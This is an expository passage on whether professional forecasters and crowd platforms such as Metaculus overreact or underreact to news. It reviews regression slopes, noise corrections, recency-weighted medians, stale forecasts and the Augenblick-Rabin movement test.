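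There is some evidence that the size of the laboratory bias doesn't carry over to professionals. Afrouzi and colleagues found that stock analysts underreacted when forecasting sales at most companies. But as in the experiment, the analysts' slopes were more negative where sales growth was less persistent.

Professional forecasters also have more at stake than a few dollars. Afrouzi and colleagues chose not to test different levels of pay, partly because paying some participants ten or twenty times as much as others would raise fairness concerns. They doubt that higher pay would remove the bias, since biases also appear in high-stakes business decisions. But professional incentives also include reputation and the wish to stand out, which these experiments deliberately exclude.

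The main experiment can't show how averaging affects overreaction, because each participant saw a different series and had no private sources of information. Duffy and colleagues partly address this limitation, but they gave everyone equally accurate signals with independent noise. Professional forecasters choose their own sources, which differ in quality and often overlap, and they may read one another's forecasts.

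## Disputes over whether the two findings hold

Researchers who use surveys have to infer overreaction and underreaction from slopes, and economists have challenged that inference. Some argue that noise distorts the slopes. Others doubt that the slopes are stable enough to be useful, or that they reveal anything about psychology.

### Random noise in individual forecasts

A forecaster may mistype a number, misread the question or feel unusually gloomy on the day of the survey. As with long-range forecasts, such random errors make the individual slope negative even if she responds correctly to news. Let ηₜ be the random error in this quarter's reported forecast, and ηₜ₋₁ the one in last quarter's forecast of the same outcome. Then

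measured error = true error − ηₜ

measured revision = true revision + ηₜ − ηₜ₋₁

Because ηₜ enters the two with opposite signs, a Bayesian forecaster whose reports contain noise with variance N has a slope of

−N(1 − φ) / variance of measured revisions

where φ is the correlation between the noise in one quarter and the next.

In *Quantifying noise in survey expectations*, Juodis and Kučinskas (2023) estimated the noise in about 6,000 forecasts of quarterly inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. They assumed that a few common influences, such as oil prices, affect everyone's forecasts to different degrees. They estimated each forecaster's usual response to these influences and counted the remainder as noise. This noise made up roughly 10 to 30 percent of individuals' mean squared error. If the remainder contained useful information, it should help predict inflation, but it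 did so for only 2 to 5 percent of forecasters, about as many as would be expected by chance.

Juodis and Kučinskas then worked backward from the slopes to the noise that would explain them if forecasters were Bayesian. The table gives the standard deviation of noise in percentage points, assuming that φ is zero:

| Inflation forecast for | Individual slope | Noise needed to explain the slope | Noise found |
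|---|---|---|---|
| Current quarter | −0.36 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Next quarter | −0.34 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Two quarters ahead | −0.33 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Three quarters ahead | −0.32 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

They conclude that the negative slopes are probably real. Reporting error could explain the slopes only if it made up most of the noise, and some of the noise presumably comes from private signals instead. A Bayesian forecaster already discounts the noise in those signals, so it doesn't make her slope negative.

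However, in a separate exercise on forecasts for the next quarter, Juodis and Kučinskas found that a Bayesian model with noisy signals fits only if about half of the noise is reporting error. By the formula above, that much reporting error would produce a slope of about −0.25, compared with the actual −0.34. Reporting error could therefore explain much of the apparent overreaction in these forecasts.

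A mistake in one quarter's price index should distort forecasts of growth over a full year less than forecasts of quarterly growth. Panelists report the index's level for each quarter. Researchers convert the change between quarters into an annual rate, which roughly quadruples the effect of the mistake, but growth over a full year needs no such conversion.

Bordalo and colleagues, who used annual growth, also tested for noise directly. They first dropped extreme forecasts, which should remove most typing errors. They then used revisions of forecasts for three quarters ahead to predict the errors of forecasts for two quarters ahead. A mistake in only one of the two forecasts can't link the revisions to the errors, but a forecaster who overreacts probably does so in both. The individual slopes were still strongly negative.

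This is a good reply to the worry about isolated mistakes, but it doesn't rule out a gloomy mood that lowers all of a panelist's forecasts at once. The estimate of θ based on the variances of errors and revisions doesn't rule this out either, since noise increases both variances.

None of this affects the consensus slopes much, because independent noise mostly cancels out when forecasts are averaged. In Juodis and Kučinskas's data, the consensus slopes were all positive, between 0.35 and 1.15.

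### Short histories, revised data and lopsided incentives

Most panelists stay for only a few years, and short histories can bias regressions that give each panelist a separate intercept. The bias is large only when revisions are persistent, and Bordalo and colleagues found almost no persistence in individuals' revisions. With separate intercepts, individual slopes were negative in 16 of the 22 series and significantly so in 12, more than in the pooled regressions. They also resampled the data in blocks of 20 quarters to see how much the results depend on particular periods. The median panelist's slope was significantly negative in 13 series.

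Bordalo and colleagues also repeated the regressions with the most recent official figures instead of the first ones and got similar slopes.

Another objection is that forecasters may not be trying to minimize squared errors. A forecaster who fears being too low will shade her forecasts upward, and more so when she is less certain. As her uncertainty changes, so does the shading, and her revisions can then predict her errors. But her forecasts should also be too high on average, and for most variables except interest rates, the average error is close to zero. About 60 percent of individual economic forecasters have an average error that is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Such shading is therefore unlikely to explain the general pattern, though it may affect some of the remaining 40 percent.

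### Noise in public signals

Public noise lowers the consensus slope, as in the crowd example. When half of the precision is public, the Bayesian slope is only 0.5. Converting that slope into a gain gives two-thirds, but the forecasters' true combined gain is one-third. Consensus slopes therefore tend to understate how much information forecasters lack, and correcting this bias strengthens the case for consensus underreaction.

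McElroy and Sheng correct for public noise with instrumental variables and find underreaction in both consensus and individual forecasts. An instrumental variable here is one that moves with forecast revisions but is unrelated to the noise. The regression uses only the part of each revision that the instrument predicts.

Their result for individuals may be compatible with the finding of overreaction, although the two seem to conflict. Suppose the instrument is a measure of x that forecasters never saw. In the example with only private signals, when x is one point higher, a Bayesian's forecast is on average a third of a point higher and her error is two-thirds of a point higher. Her instrumental-variable slope is therefore 2, although her ordinary slope is 0. Someone who overreacts by 50 percent has an instrumental-variable slope of 1 and an ordinary slope of −1/3. Both people seem to underreact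 when judged by the instrumental-variable slope, because neither knows x.

If forecasters did know the instrument, a Bayesian would have a slope of zero with either method, and a positive instrumental-variable slope would mean that a forecaster had neglected something she knew.

### Correcting forecasts in real time

A regression on fifty years of data uses information that forecasters didn't have for most of those years. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation* (Eva and Winkler, 2023) therefore examines whether anyone could have used the slopes to improve forecasts at the time.

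In an out-of-sample test, Eva and Winkler estimated each slope from the first 40 quarters of data, multiplied it by the latest revision and added the result to the latest forecast. They then moved forward one quarter at a time, updating the slope with only the outcomes already published, and compared the squared errors of the corrected and original forecasts. To judge whether an improvement could be due to chance, they simulated 10,000 histories in which the errors were unpredictable.

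They did this for three-quarter-ahead forecasts of 12 economic variables and 11 interest rates and spreads, with data up to 2022. The table shows how much the corrections reduced squared errors for some of these series. A negative number means the correction made forecasts worse.

| Variable | Consensus forecasts | Individual forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP | −10.1% | 1.1% |
| Real GDP | −11.9% | 2.2% |
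| GDP-deflator inflation | −2.3% | 0.7% |
| Unemployment rate | −25.1% | −11.4% |
| Federal government consumption | −1.2% | 8.2% |
| State and local government consumption | −2.7% | 12.3% |
| Federal funds rate | 20.3% | 8.0% |
| Ten-year Treasury rate | −0.1% | −0.3% |

Correcting the consensus significantly improved forecasts for only three of the 12 economic variables: consumer price inflation, industrial production and housing starts. Correcting individual forecasts helped for six of those variables, and for 12 of the 23 series overall, but most of the gains were small outside interest rates and government consumption.

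Much of the accuracy lost by correcting consensus forecasts of real GDP came from a single year, when the pandemic began. Forecasters cut their growth forecasts, and the correction, which is designed to offset underreaction, cut them further. The economy then recovered faster than even the original forecasts implied. The same correction had worked well after the 2008 financial crisis. Correcting individual forecasts of real GDP improved their accuracy, and most of that improvement came from the pandemic period.

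Interest rates are a clear exception to the generally poor results. For decades, forecasters' predictions of rates were too high, and adjusting for their average past error reduced squared errors by 6 to 40 percent, depending on the rate. Eva and Winkler think this constant error also explains why revisions predict interest-rate errors in their test. Their regressions leave out the intercept, so when rates keep falling, negative revisions go with negative errors.

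The constant error is probably only part of the explanation. For the federal funds rate, correcting for it reduced squared errors by only 6 percent, compared with 20 percent for the correction based on revisions. For the ten-year rate, the constant error mattered much more, and the correction based on revisions didn't help at all. This contrast suggests that forecasters do underreact when they forecast short-term rates.

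The other exception is that individual forecasts are too far apart. A panelist who was more optimistic than the consensus last quarter tends to be too optimistic again this quarter. Correcting for this tendency improved individual forecasts for all 23 variables, by 1 to 21 percent, and the gains built up steadily over time. Eva and Winkler consider it the most reliable departure from rational expectations among professionals. Overconfidence in private information could explain it, as could a wish to stand out.

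Forecasters aren't necessarily rational just because a bias fails an out-of-sample test. Eva and Winkler acknowledge that these tests are worse than ordinary regressions at detecting a stable bias. A small or changing bias may also be real, even though forecasters can't estimate it soon enough to correct it.

Farmer (2023), in *Discussion of "A Comprehensive Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation"*, supports out-of-sample testing but warns that Eva and Winkler ran so many tests that some of the successes are almost certainly due to chance. Farmer also repeats the point that a nonzero slope may reflect missing information rather than a behavioral bias.

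### Separating private from public news

If people overreact to some news and underreact to other news, a single slope mixes the two and may predict poorly. Taipliadis (2024), in *Heterogeneous Responses to Signals and the Predictability of Forecast Errors*, tested this idea on stock analysts' forecasts of US companies' revenues. As in the surveys, the ordinary individual slope was of little use, and correcting the analysts' forecasts with it made them slightly worse between 2005 and 2023 at every horizon from one to five quarters.

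These analysts can revise on any day, which let Taipliadis estimate a consensus for every day after filtering out swings in general optimism. In a version of the study from December 2025, he divided each revision into three parts:

| Part of the revision | What it measures | Coefficient, one quarter ahead | Coefficient, three quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public news | The analyst's usual response to a change in the consensus | 0.02 | 0.09 |
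| Correction | The gap between the old consensus and her old forecast | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Private news | The remainder | −0.73 | −0.65 |

The coefficient of −0.73 on the private part of analysts' revisions means they should have taken back almost three-quarters of that part. The positive coefficient on the correction means they moved too little from their own old forecasts toward the consensus. Adjusting for all three parts reduced squared errors by 14.9 percent for forecasts one quarter ahead, 7.1 percent for three quarters and 4.1 percent for six.

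Almost all of this improvement comes from the private news and the correction. Public news makes up about 43 percent of an average revision, but adding it to the other two parts in the one-quarter regression explained practically no more of the errors. At longer horizons, analysts underreacted to public news, but only when it was bad.

Both useful parts depend on how far an analyst is from the consensus, so the result supports Eva and Winkler's finding that individual forecasts are too far apart, using different forecasters and a different kind of outcome. It doesn't settle why, because the private part is whatever the other two parts leave over and so includes random noise, which also makes its coefficient negative. Moving a forecast toward the consensus helps whatever the reason.

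Kučinskas and Peters find a similar contrast in individual inflation forecasts without relying on forecast revisions. They compare how the forecasts and inflation itself respond to the same shocks. Individuals underreact to shocks that affect the whole economy but overreact to idiosyncratic shocks, which move only their own forecasts.

An individual slope can be negative even when every forecaster underreacts to economy-wide news. Suppose an economy-wide shock with a variance of 1 should move forecasts one for one, but everyone's forecast moves by only 0.8 of the shock. Each forecast also contains idiosyncratic noise with a variance of 0.36, unrelated to the outcome. The covariance between an individual's error and revision is 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.36 = −0.20, and the variance of the revision is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, so the individual slope is −0.20. The noise cancels out in the consensus, whose slope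 is 0.2/0.8 = +0.25.

Kučinskas and Peters compare individuals with someone who has full information. By that standard, even the Bayesians in the crowd example show both patterns, since each moves by only a third of x but also by a third of her own noise. So their result doesn't contradict the claim that individuals overreact to their own information.

### Slopes that change over time

Consensus underreaction in inflation forecasts may come largely from the 1970s. In *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, Tabor summarizes a 2025 working paper with the economist Roman Frydman. They split the inflation forecasts in the *Survey of Professional Forecasters* into three periods. The consensus slope was 1.12 in the 1970s (standard error 0.60) but only 0.07 from 1980 to 2019 (standard error 0.14). It was positive again in 2020 and 2021, but those years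 have only eight observations.

Frydman and Tabor then used an algorithm to search for the dates when the slope changed. The slope was significantly positive only from the second quarter of 1972 to the first quarter of 1974. Using a different method, Eva and Winkler similarly found that most of the improvement in GDP-deflator forecasts came from around 1975, even when they estimated the slope from the whole sample.

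This is a serious problem for the best-known example of consensus underreaction, but not for every other variable. In Bordalo and colleagues' investment forecasts, which begin only in 1981, the consensus slope is 1.06 (0.36) for business investment and 1.22 (0.33) for housing investment. Their series for consumer price inflation also begins in 1981, but its slope is only 0.29 (0.22). Underreaction after 1980 therefore seems weak for inflation but strong for some other parts of the economy.

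The individual slopes for inflation are unstable too. In *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH*, Frydman and Stillwagon (2021) compared how these slopes changed over time with the predictions of eight models, of which four were versions of diagnostic expectations and three assumed rational expectations. None could account for the changes. A later version, Frydman (2021), reports the same failure for seven models.

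Forecasters who are rationally learning about a changing economy can also make errors that look predictable once the whole history is known.

A changing slope isn't easy to correct for. Eva and Winkler repeated their test, estimating each slope from only the latest 40 quarters so that older data wouldn't distort it. This generally didn't help, because estimates from so few quarters were too imprecise.

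### Machine forecasts with the same slopes

Algorithms can fail the error-on-revision test as well. In *Behavioral Machine Learning?*, Frank, Gao and Yang (2025) trained several machine-learning methods to forecast US companies' earnings and applied the test to their output. The slopes were near zero for forecasts one year ahead but strongly negative for two years ahead. Human analysts underreacted somewhat at one year and had slopes near zero at two. The algorithms were also more accurate, with a mean squared error 7 percent lower than the analysts' from 1986 to 2019.

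Frank and colleagues attribute these slopes to noisy data combined with shrinkage. Shrinkage means deliberately making a forecast respond less to the data than past patterns suggest, because some of those patterns are due to chance. It introduces a small bias but can make forecasts more accurate overall.

In their model, a fundamental with persistence ρ and variance S drives earnings. The forecaster sees only a signal of it, which contains fresh noise with variance N each period. If λ is the strength of the shrinkage, the slope is

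[(1 − ρ²)λ − ρ²N] / [(1 − ρ²)S + (1 + ρ²)N]

Shrinkage raises the slope because the forecaster responds too little to real changes, and noise lowers it because she also responds to false ones. With ρ at 0.8, S at 1 and N at 0.5, the slope is −0.27 without shrinkage, 0.03 when λ is 1 and 0.34 when λ is 2. The same forecaster can therefore seem to overreact or underreact depending on the value of λ.

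Frank and colleagues tested this by varying the amount of shrinkage in their algorithms, and the slopes changed in the predicted direction. Slopes were also more negative for young companies and those that spend heavily on research, whose earnings are harder to judge. They also compared 173 analysts who had degrees in technical subjects, such as statistics, with 685 who didn't. After 2013, when free software had made these methods easy to use, the technically trained analysts shifted sharply toward overreaction, while the others changed only a little. This difference is suggestive, but the two groups may also differ in the companies they cover or in how their jobs changed.

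The model is less convincing as a defense of rational forecasters. Its forecaster uses only the latest signal. A Bayesian would combine that signal with her old forecast, and her slope would be zero if she knew how the series behaved. The negative slope in the example without shrinkage therefore comes from ignoring the useful information in earlier signals. Shrinkage only raises the slope, so it can't explain overreaction on its own.

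Still, the algorithms have no reputation to protect and no memory of the kind that diagnostic expectations describe, so their slopes show that a negative coefficient isn't enough to establish a psychological cause. The coefficient could also come from a statistical method that works well overall but uses some information badly.

### Which claims hold up best

The best-supported claim is that individual forecasters' predictions differ too much from one another. Correcting for this improves accuracy in real time for every variable Eva and Winkler tested, and a similar correction works for stock analysts. Noise may cause some of the excess differences, but that doesn't make the correction less useful.

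Independent noise can't create consensus underreaction at horizons of up to a year, and public noise tends to hide it. But the size of the underreaction varies so much between variables and periods that a fixed correction often makes forecasts less accurate. The evidence is strongest for short-term interest rates and weak for inflation between 1980 and 2019.

The claim that individuals overreact to news in general is less secure. Negative slopes are common and hold up in most of the checks, but noise could explain much of the pattern, and forecasters often underreact to public news. A safer claim is that they give too much weight to whatever sets their own forecast apart.

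The weakest claim is that one stable number, whether a slope or a value of θ, describes how forecasters react. This is doubtful because the estimates differ between variables, and it is even harder to defend because they also change over time.

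## How stale forecasts and recency weights slow a crowd median

Panelists in a quarterly survey submit new forecasts at about the same time, so their average includes no old forecasts. On crowd platforms, people update when they notice some news or have a spare moment, so the platform has to combine this morning's forecasts with others that may be months old. The combined forecast can lag behind the news even if everyone who updates does so perfectly.

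### How Metaculus calculates its median

As of November 2026, Metaculus keeps only the latest forecast from each person, numbers these forecasts from oldest to newest, and gives the newer ones more weight. Under the formula the site has long used, forecast number n has a weight proportional to e^√n. On a yes-or-no question, the site displays the weighted median, the probability with half the total weight on either side. Forecasts by bots don't count unless a user chooses to include them.

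With 100 forecasters, the newest forecast has about 19 times the weight of the 50th and 8,100 times the weight of the oldest. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* calls the result a "time-weighted aggregation," but the weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not their dates, so a six-month-old forecast on a neglected question still gets the most weight if it is the newest.

Forecasts on Metaculus used to stand until the forecaster changed them. By February 2025, forecasters could also withdraw forecasts they no longer wanted to update, and that June Metaculus announced changes to a system that withdraws forecasts automatically. A forecast now expires by default after 10 percent of the question's lifetime, unless the forecaster updates or reaffirms it. The site emails a reminder first, and users can change the percentage in their settings.

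By default, a forecast on a question open for five months expires after about two weeks, but one on a question open from 2020 to 2040 can stand for two years without anyone reconsidering it. Expiry is therefore least effective at removing stale forecasts from long-running questions, where news has the most time to accumulate.

Metaculus users now have more reason to reaffirm their forecasts. In 2023, Metaculus told them that reaffirming wouldn't affect their own scores but should make the aggregate more accurate. Now anyone who lets a forecast expire stops earning points on that question until they forecast again.

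Withdrawals can also move the median when nobody has changed their mind. In a simplified example from Metaculus, three people forecast 80, 60 and 20 percent. When the one at 60 withdraws, the median falls from 60 to 50 percent. Someone studying the displayed median would count this as a 10-point revision.

### How many updates it takes

Suppose some news comes out, and everyone who updates moves above all the older forecasts. The weighted median reaches the new forecasts only when they have at least half of the total weight. If k of N forecasters have updated, their share of the weight is

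share = (sum of e^√n from n = N − k + 1 to N) / (sum of e^√n from n = 1 to N)

| Active forecasters | Updates needed with equal weights | Updates needed with recency weights | Share of forecasters who must update with recency weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 13 | 6 | 24% |
| 100 | 51 | 13 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 501 | 42 | 4% |

Among 100 forecasters, the 12 most recent updates carry 49.8 percent of the weight, just short of half. In a large crowd of N forecasters, the k most recent updates carry a share of about 1 − e^(−k/(2√N)), so reaching half takes about 1.4 × √N updates. The updates must come from different people, because a second update by the same person only replaces the first.

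The median starts to move before that point. Suppose the old forecasts are spread evenly between 10 and 30 percent, regardless of their age, and everyone who updates goes to 50 percent:

| People who have updated | Median with 100 forecasters | Median with 1,000 forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 23% | 21% |
| 10 | 28% | 22% |
| 13 | 50% | 22% |
| 30 | 50% | 26% |
| 42 | 50% | 50% |

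The median at first climbs gradually through the old forecasts, then jumps. This fits Metaculus's rule of thumb that about √N forecasters must update to change the median substantially. A weighted mean would move more smoothly and, with 100 forecasters, would already be at 33 percent after ten updates.

On date questions, the displayed median moves more like a mean, because each forecaster spreads probability over many dates. The site combines these distributions using the recency weights and displays the median of the result. A forecaster who updates may move only part of their probability past the old median, which makes a sudden jump less likely.

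### Busy and quiet questions

The same news can make the median jump on one question and drift slowly on another. If 13 of the 100 forecasters update on the day of the news, the median reaches 50 percent that day. If only one more forecaster updates every three days, the median takes more than five weeks to get there. A chart of the slower question would seem to show forecasters gradually changing their minds, although each person went straight from the old forecast to the new one.

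A larger crowd needs more updates to shift its median, but from a smaller share of its members. If 1 percent of forecasters update each day, the median takes 13 days to cross over to the updated forecasts in a crowd of 100 and less than five days in a crowd of 1,000. If both crowds get the same number of updates each day, however, the larger one takes about three times as long. Automatic withdrawal shortens the delay by shrinking the active crowd. If 800 of 1,000 forecasts expire, the number of updates needed falls from 42 to 18.

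Some new forecasts contain no new information. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) warned that scoring rules encouraged people to copy the community's forecast on many questions, and that those who did rarely updated. One of its authors, a top-50 forecaster on Metaculus, thought that thoughtless copying could get someone into the top 100 within months. Metaculus has since dropped the points system it used then, so the incentive may be weaker now.

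Recency weights make copying more harmful because a copied forecast counts as fresh. In the example with 100 forecasters, the first ten people to update have 43 percent of the weight. If ten others then copy the displayed median of 28 percent, the copies get 43 percent of the weight, and the share held by the first ten, who reacted to the news, falls to 26 percent.

### When recency weights overshoot

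Recency weights can also make a median move too far. Suppose the news justifies a forecast of 35 percent, but the 20 most excitable of the 100 forecasters update first, to 50. Their recent forecasts carry 69 percent of the weight, so the median rises to 50. If calmer forecasters then update to 35 at a rate of one every three days, the median stays at 50 until the seventh updates, which takes three weeks.

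With equal weights, the median after the first 20 updates would be only about 23 percent, which is too low. Recency weights replace that underreaction with an overreaction. Averaging doesn't cancel the errors of the first people to update, because those errors are all in the same direction. The median may then overreact even if the typical forecaster, who hasn't updated yet, would respond correctly.

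Recency weights also add noise. An average of 100 forecasters with these weights is about as noisy as an equally weighted average of 34. Any rule that responds faster by relying on fewer people has this problem.

### Other ways to combine old and new forecasts

The simplest alternative is a window that keeps recent forecasts and drops the rest. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) applies such a rule to Good Judgment Project data, which include 694,442 forecasts on 303 questions. The rule keeps the most recent 72 percent of forecasts and also accounts for how often each person updates.

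Himmelstein, Budescu and Han (2023), in *The Wisdom of Timely Crowds*, start from the idea that forecasts should become more accurate as information accumulates. Later research tested two rules from their work. One uses only the newest 20 percent of forecasts. The other, exponential decay, reduces the weight of every existing forecast by a fixed percentage each time a new one arrives.

Both rules discard old forecasts even when nothing has happened. *Kairosis* (Hassoun, MacKay and Powell, 2025) describes a method meant to discount old forecasts only when the crowd seems to have changed its mind. For each point in the sequence of forecasts, the method estimates the probability that the latest real change happened there. It starts by assuming a one-in-ten chance of a change between any two consecutive forecasts. It then sorts the forecasts into five equal ranges, from 0–20 percent to 80–100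 percent, and checks whether their pattern differs before and after each point.

A forecast's weight is the probability that it came after the latest change. If there is an 80 percent chance that the latest change came just before forecast 61 and a 20 percent chance that there was no change, forecasts 1 to 60 get a weight of 0.2 and later ones get 1. If the pattern never clearly changes, the weights stay close to exponential decay.

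Hassoun and colleagues tested Kairosis on 650 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, which were open for 145 days and received 893 forecasts on average. They scored each method at an early, a middle and a late date. The table gives the average squared errors of the weighted medians, also called Brier scores, along with the number of new forecasts each rule needs before they have more than half of the weight:

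| Rule | New forecasts needed out of 100 | New forecasts needed out of 1,000 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 51 | 501 | 0.143 |
| Newest 72 percent | 37 | 361 | Not tested |
| Newest 20 percent | 11 | 101 | 0.143 |
| e^√n weights | 13 | 42 | Not tested |
| Exponential decay, 10 percent per forecast | 7 | 7 | 0.151 |
| Kairosis | Varies | Varies | 0.137 |

Kairosis was the most accurate, but it reduced the squared error of the plain median by only about 6 percent on the average question. Exponential decay did worse than ignoring age, probably because the newest seven forecasts have more than half of the weight, so the median follows the latest forecasters.

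These results don't show that Kairosis would beat the number Metaculus displays, because Hassoun and colleagues didn't test the e^√n weights. Their data also didn't identify forecasters, so someone who had updated five times counted five times, whereas Metaculus would count only the last forecast. With 893 forecasts, the e^√n weights would give half of the total weight to the newest 40. This would spread the weight over many more forecasts than the exponential rule does, but many fewer than the 20 percent window does.

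Kairosis doesn't distinguish between correct and mistaken changes in the crowd's opinion. Hassoun and colleagues show several questions on which an uncertain crowd made exaggerated moves in the wrong direction and Kairosis followed them. The method reduces the lag from stale forecasts but doesn't protect against overreaction.

Giving more weight to better forecasters is another option, though it doesn't directly address staleness. Metaculus did this in a second aggregate that it retired in November 2024. On questions that resolved in 2021, that aggregate's average squared error was 0.107, compared with 0.108 for the Community Prediction.

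### Market prices

In a prediction market, the price can respond to news without waiting for most participants. A trader who thinks the price is too low buys until buying more is no longer worthwhile, and one trader with enough money may move the price all the way to their own estimate. People who ignore the news have little influence unless they have left standing offers to trade at the old price. But a trader who overreacts can push the price too far just as quickly, until somebody trades against them.

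*Distilling the wisdom of crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) compared prediction markets with polls in a forecasting tournament. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of people's forecasts. But team forecasts beat the market once the researchers gave less weight to old forecasts and more to people with good records, then recalibrated the result. The advantage was largest at the start of long-running questions. Because the researchers combined these adjustments, the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from giving old forecasts less weight.

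*Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) finds that elite forecasters do better in both markets and polls, and recommends small, select crowds. It also takes fewer updates to move a small crowd's median, as long as its members keep paying attention.

### Why professionals leave forecasts unchanged

Professionals, like volunteers, let their forecasts go stale. The Bloomberg inflation forecasts showed that they often go a month or more without revising, even though everyone can see the date of their last revision. When they do revise, the typical change is about 0.25 percentage points.

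Baley and Turen explain this with a fixed penalty, κ, that a forecaster incurs whenever she revises her forecast. In their model, she wants to be accurate and cares how far she is from the consensus. If she cared only about accuracy this month, she would revise only when the squared gap between her published forecast and her actual belief exceeded κ. With κ at 0.04, she would ignore any gap smaller than 0.2 points. So her published forecast can be stale even when her belief is up to date.

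Baley and Turen simulated this model with Bayesian forecasters and found a negative individual coefficient on revisions after controlling for distance from the consensus. Infrequent updating is therefore another possible reason why individuals seem to overreact.

Professionals in these data were more likely to revise when their forecasts were far from the consensus or from a simple statistical forecast. They also revised more often in the volatile years of the financial crisis and the pandemic. The sticky-information model, in which a random share of people update each quarter, doesn't explain either pattern. If volunteers behave similarly, dramatic news should prompt many updates and move the median quickly, while a series of small developments may prompt few updates.

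### Stale forecasts and private signals cause different lags

Private signals slow a crowd down even when everyone has updated, and stale forecasts slow it further because some people haven't responded yet. In the earlier crowd example, x is 1.5 and everyone starts at 0. The average forecast is 0.5 once everyone has updated on their private signals, but only 0.2 if a random 40 percent have.

The difference between 0.2 and 0.5 comes from stale forecasts and disappears when the remaining 60 percent update. The difference between 0.5 and 1.5 remains, because each person still knows only their own signal. If the news had been public and free of noise, everyone who updated would have moved to 1.5, and the whole lag would have come from stale forecasts.

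The two lags also need different corrections. Dropping old forecasts can raise the average from 0.2 to at most 0.5. Extremizing can correct for private signals, but the right multiplier is 3 when everyone has updated and 7.5 when only 40 percent have. Someone who chose 7.5 while most forecasts were stale, and kept using it after everyone had updated, would turn an average of 0.5 into 3.75 instead of the correct 1.5.

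On Metaculus, people can usually see the current median and read one another's comments, which should reduce the lag from private signals. The lag from stale forecasts may also be short on popular questions, since *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* found slight momentum over one day on the largest questions and none over two days.

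## Evidence on updating by crowd forecasters

One of the few published measurements of how a crowd median moves over time shows slight momentum on Metaculus's largest questions. Unlike the survey studies, studies of crowd forecasters rarely compare revisions with later errors. Most look only at how the forecasts move, and the two methods can give different answers about the same people.

### Does one day's change predict the next?

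A blogger noticed that a Metaculus forecast was falling almost every day, which could mean it was slow to respond to news. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* tests whether this was typical by correlating each day's change in the public median with the next day's on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions. This is a daily version of Nordhaus's test of whether revisions predict later revisions.

Changes in the median tended to reverse: if it rose one day, it was more likely to fall the next. Momentum appeared only on the questions with the most forecasts, where the author estimated a correlation of roughly 0.1 by eye from a chart. In the sticky-information model, a coefficient of 0.1 means that the median makes 90 percent of its move on the first day and nearly all of it within two days.

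The author suspects that noise causes the reversals. On a question with few forecasters, one odd forecast can shift the median, and the next person to update shifts it back. If V is the variance of daily changes without noise, N is the variance of the noise in each day's median, and the true correlation is 0.1, the measured correlation is

(0.1V − N) / (V + 2N)

This is zero when N is only a tenth of V, and negative when N is larger. A median can be both slow to update and noisy, so the reversals on small questions don't show that the forecasters on those questions respond quickly.

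The estimate of 0.1 has no standard error, and the author admits to searching hard for momentum and not being fully convinced that it exists. A daily test also detects the slowest-moving medians poorly, because if updates arrive gradually over several weeks, each day's drift is tiny compared with the noise.

### Why a steady decline can be rational

A forecast can fall every day without being slow to update. A reader's comment on the post gives the example of rolling a ten-sided die once a day and forecasting whether a zero will come up within ten days. The correct forecast starts at 65 percent. If no zero appears, it falls to 61 percent after one roll, 57 percent after two and 10 percent after nine. On the first day, the forecast has a 90 percent chance of dropping about 4 points and a 10 percent chance of jumping 35, so the average change is zero.

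*Rational predictions often update predictably* (2023) argues that rational forecasts often move in a predictable direction. Whenever a forecast isn't at 50 percent and the forecaster expects to learn more, it is more likely to move one way than the other. For example, a candidate with a 60 percent chance of winning an election will probably win, so the forecast will probably rise. But it will fall further if the candidate loses than it will rise if the candidate wins.

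A single chart of a declining forecast is therefore weak evidence of whether people update well. Researchers need to examine many questions, including those where the event happened and the forecast suddenly jumped.

### Comparing movement with uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, developed a test that doesn't require knowing what news people received. It checks whether people who change their minds a lot also end up much more certain on average, as they should if they update rationally.

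For a forecast with probability p, they measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50 percent and zero at 0 or 100. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the forecast. Because a Bayesian's next forecast, p₁, equals the current one, p₀, on average,

E[(p₁ − p₀)²] = E[p₁²] − p₀² = p₀(1 − p₀) − E[p₁(1 − p₁)]

The left side is the expected movement and the right side is the expected fall in uncertainty. Summing over all steps until the outcome is known gives a total expected movement of p₀(1 − p₀).

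Their example is a forecast that two coin flips will both land heads. It starts at 25 percent, so expected movement should be 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The table also includes two forecasters who respond wrongly to a first head. One goes to 60 percent instead of 50, and the other goes only to 40.

| Flips | Chance | Movement, Bayesian | Movement, goes to 60% | Movement, goes to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
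| Head, head | 25% | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.383 |
| Head, tail | 25% | 0.313 | 0.483 | 0.183 |
| Tail first | 50% | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Average | | 0.188 | 0.223 | 0.173 |
| Average divided by 0.1875 | | 1 | 1.19 | 0.92 |

A ratio above one means too much movement, and a ratio below one means too little. A single question can't show which is true of a forecaster, because even a Bayesian's movement on one question usually differs from the average.

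This test can detect errors that correlations between successive changes miss. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who gave each new signal 20 percent too much weight. With 100 series of forecasts, their test detected this overreaction in 62 percent of simulations, compared with 14 percent for a one-period correlation test. The weak correlations on Metaculus are thus compatible with a fair amount of overreaction. The correlation test may still be better at finding overreactions that forecasters correct in the next period.

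### Individuals move too much and market prices roughly enough

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to individuals in the Good Judgment Project, to the baseball website FanGraphs, whose algorithm updates each team's chance of winning after every play, and to the betting exchange Betfair.

| Forecasts | Events | Movement divided by uncertainty resolved |
|---|---|---|
| 3,408 Good Judgment forecasters | 291 | 1.20 |
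| FanGraphs algorithm | 11,753 | 0.93 |
| Betfair prices during sports matches | 286,257 | 1.05 |

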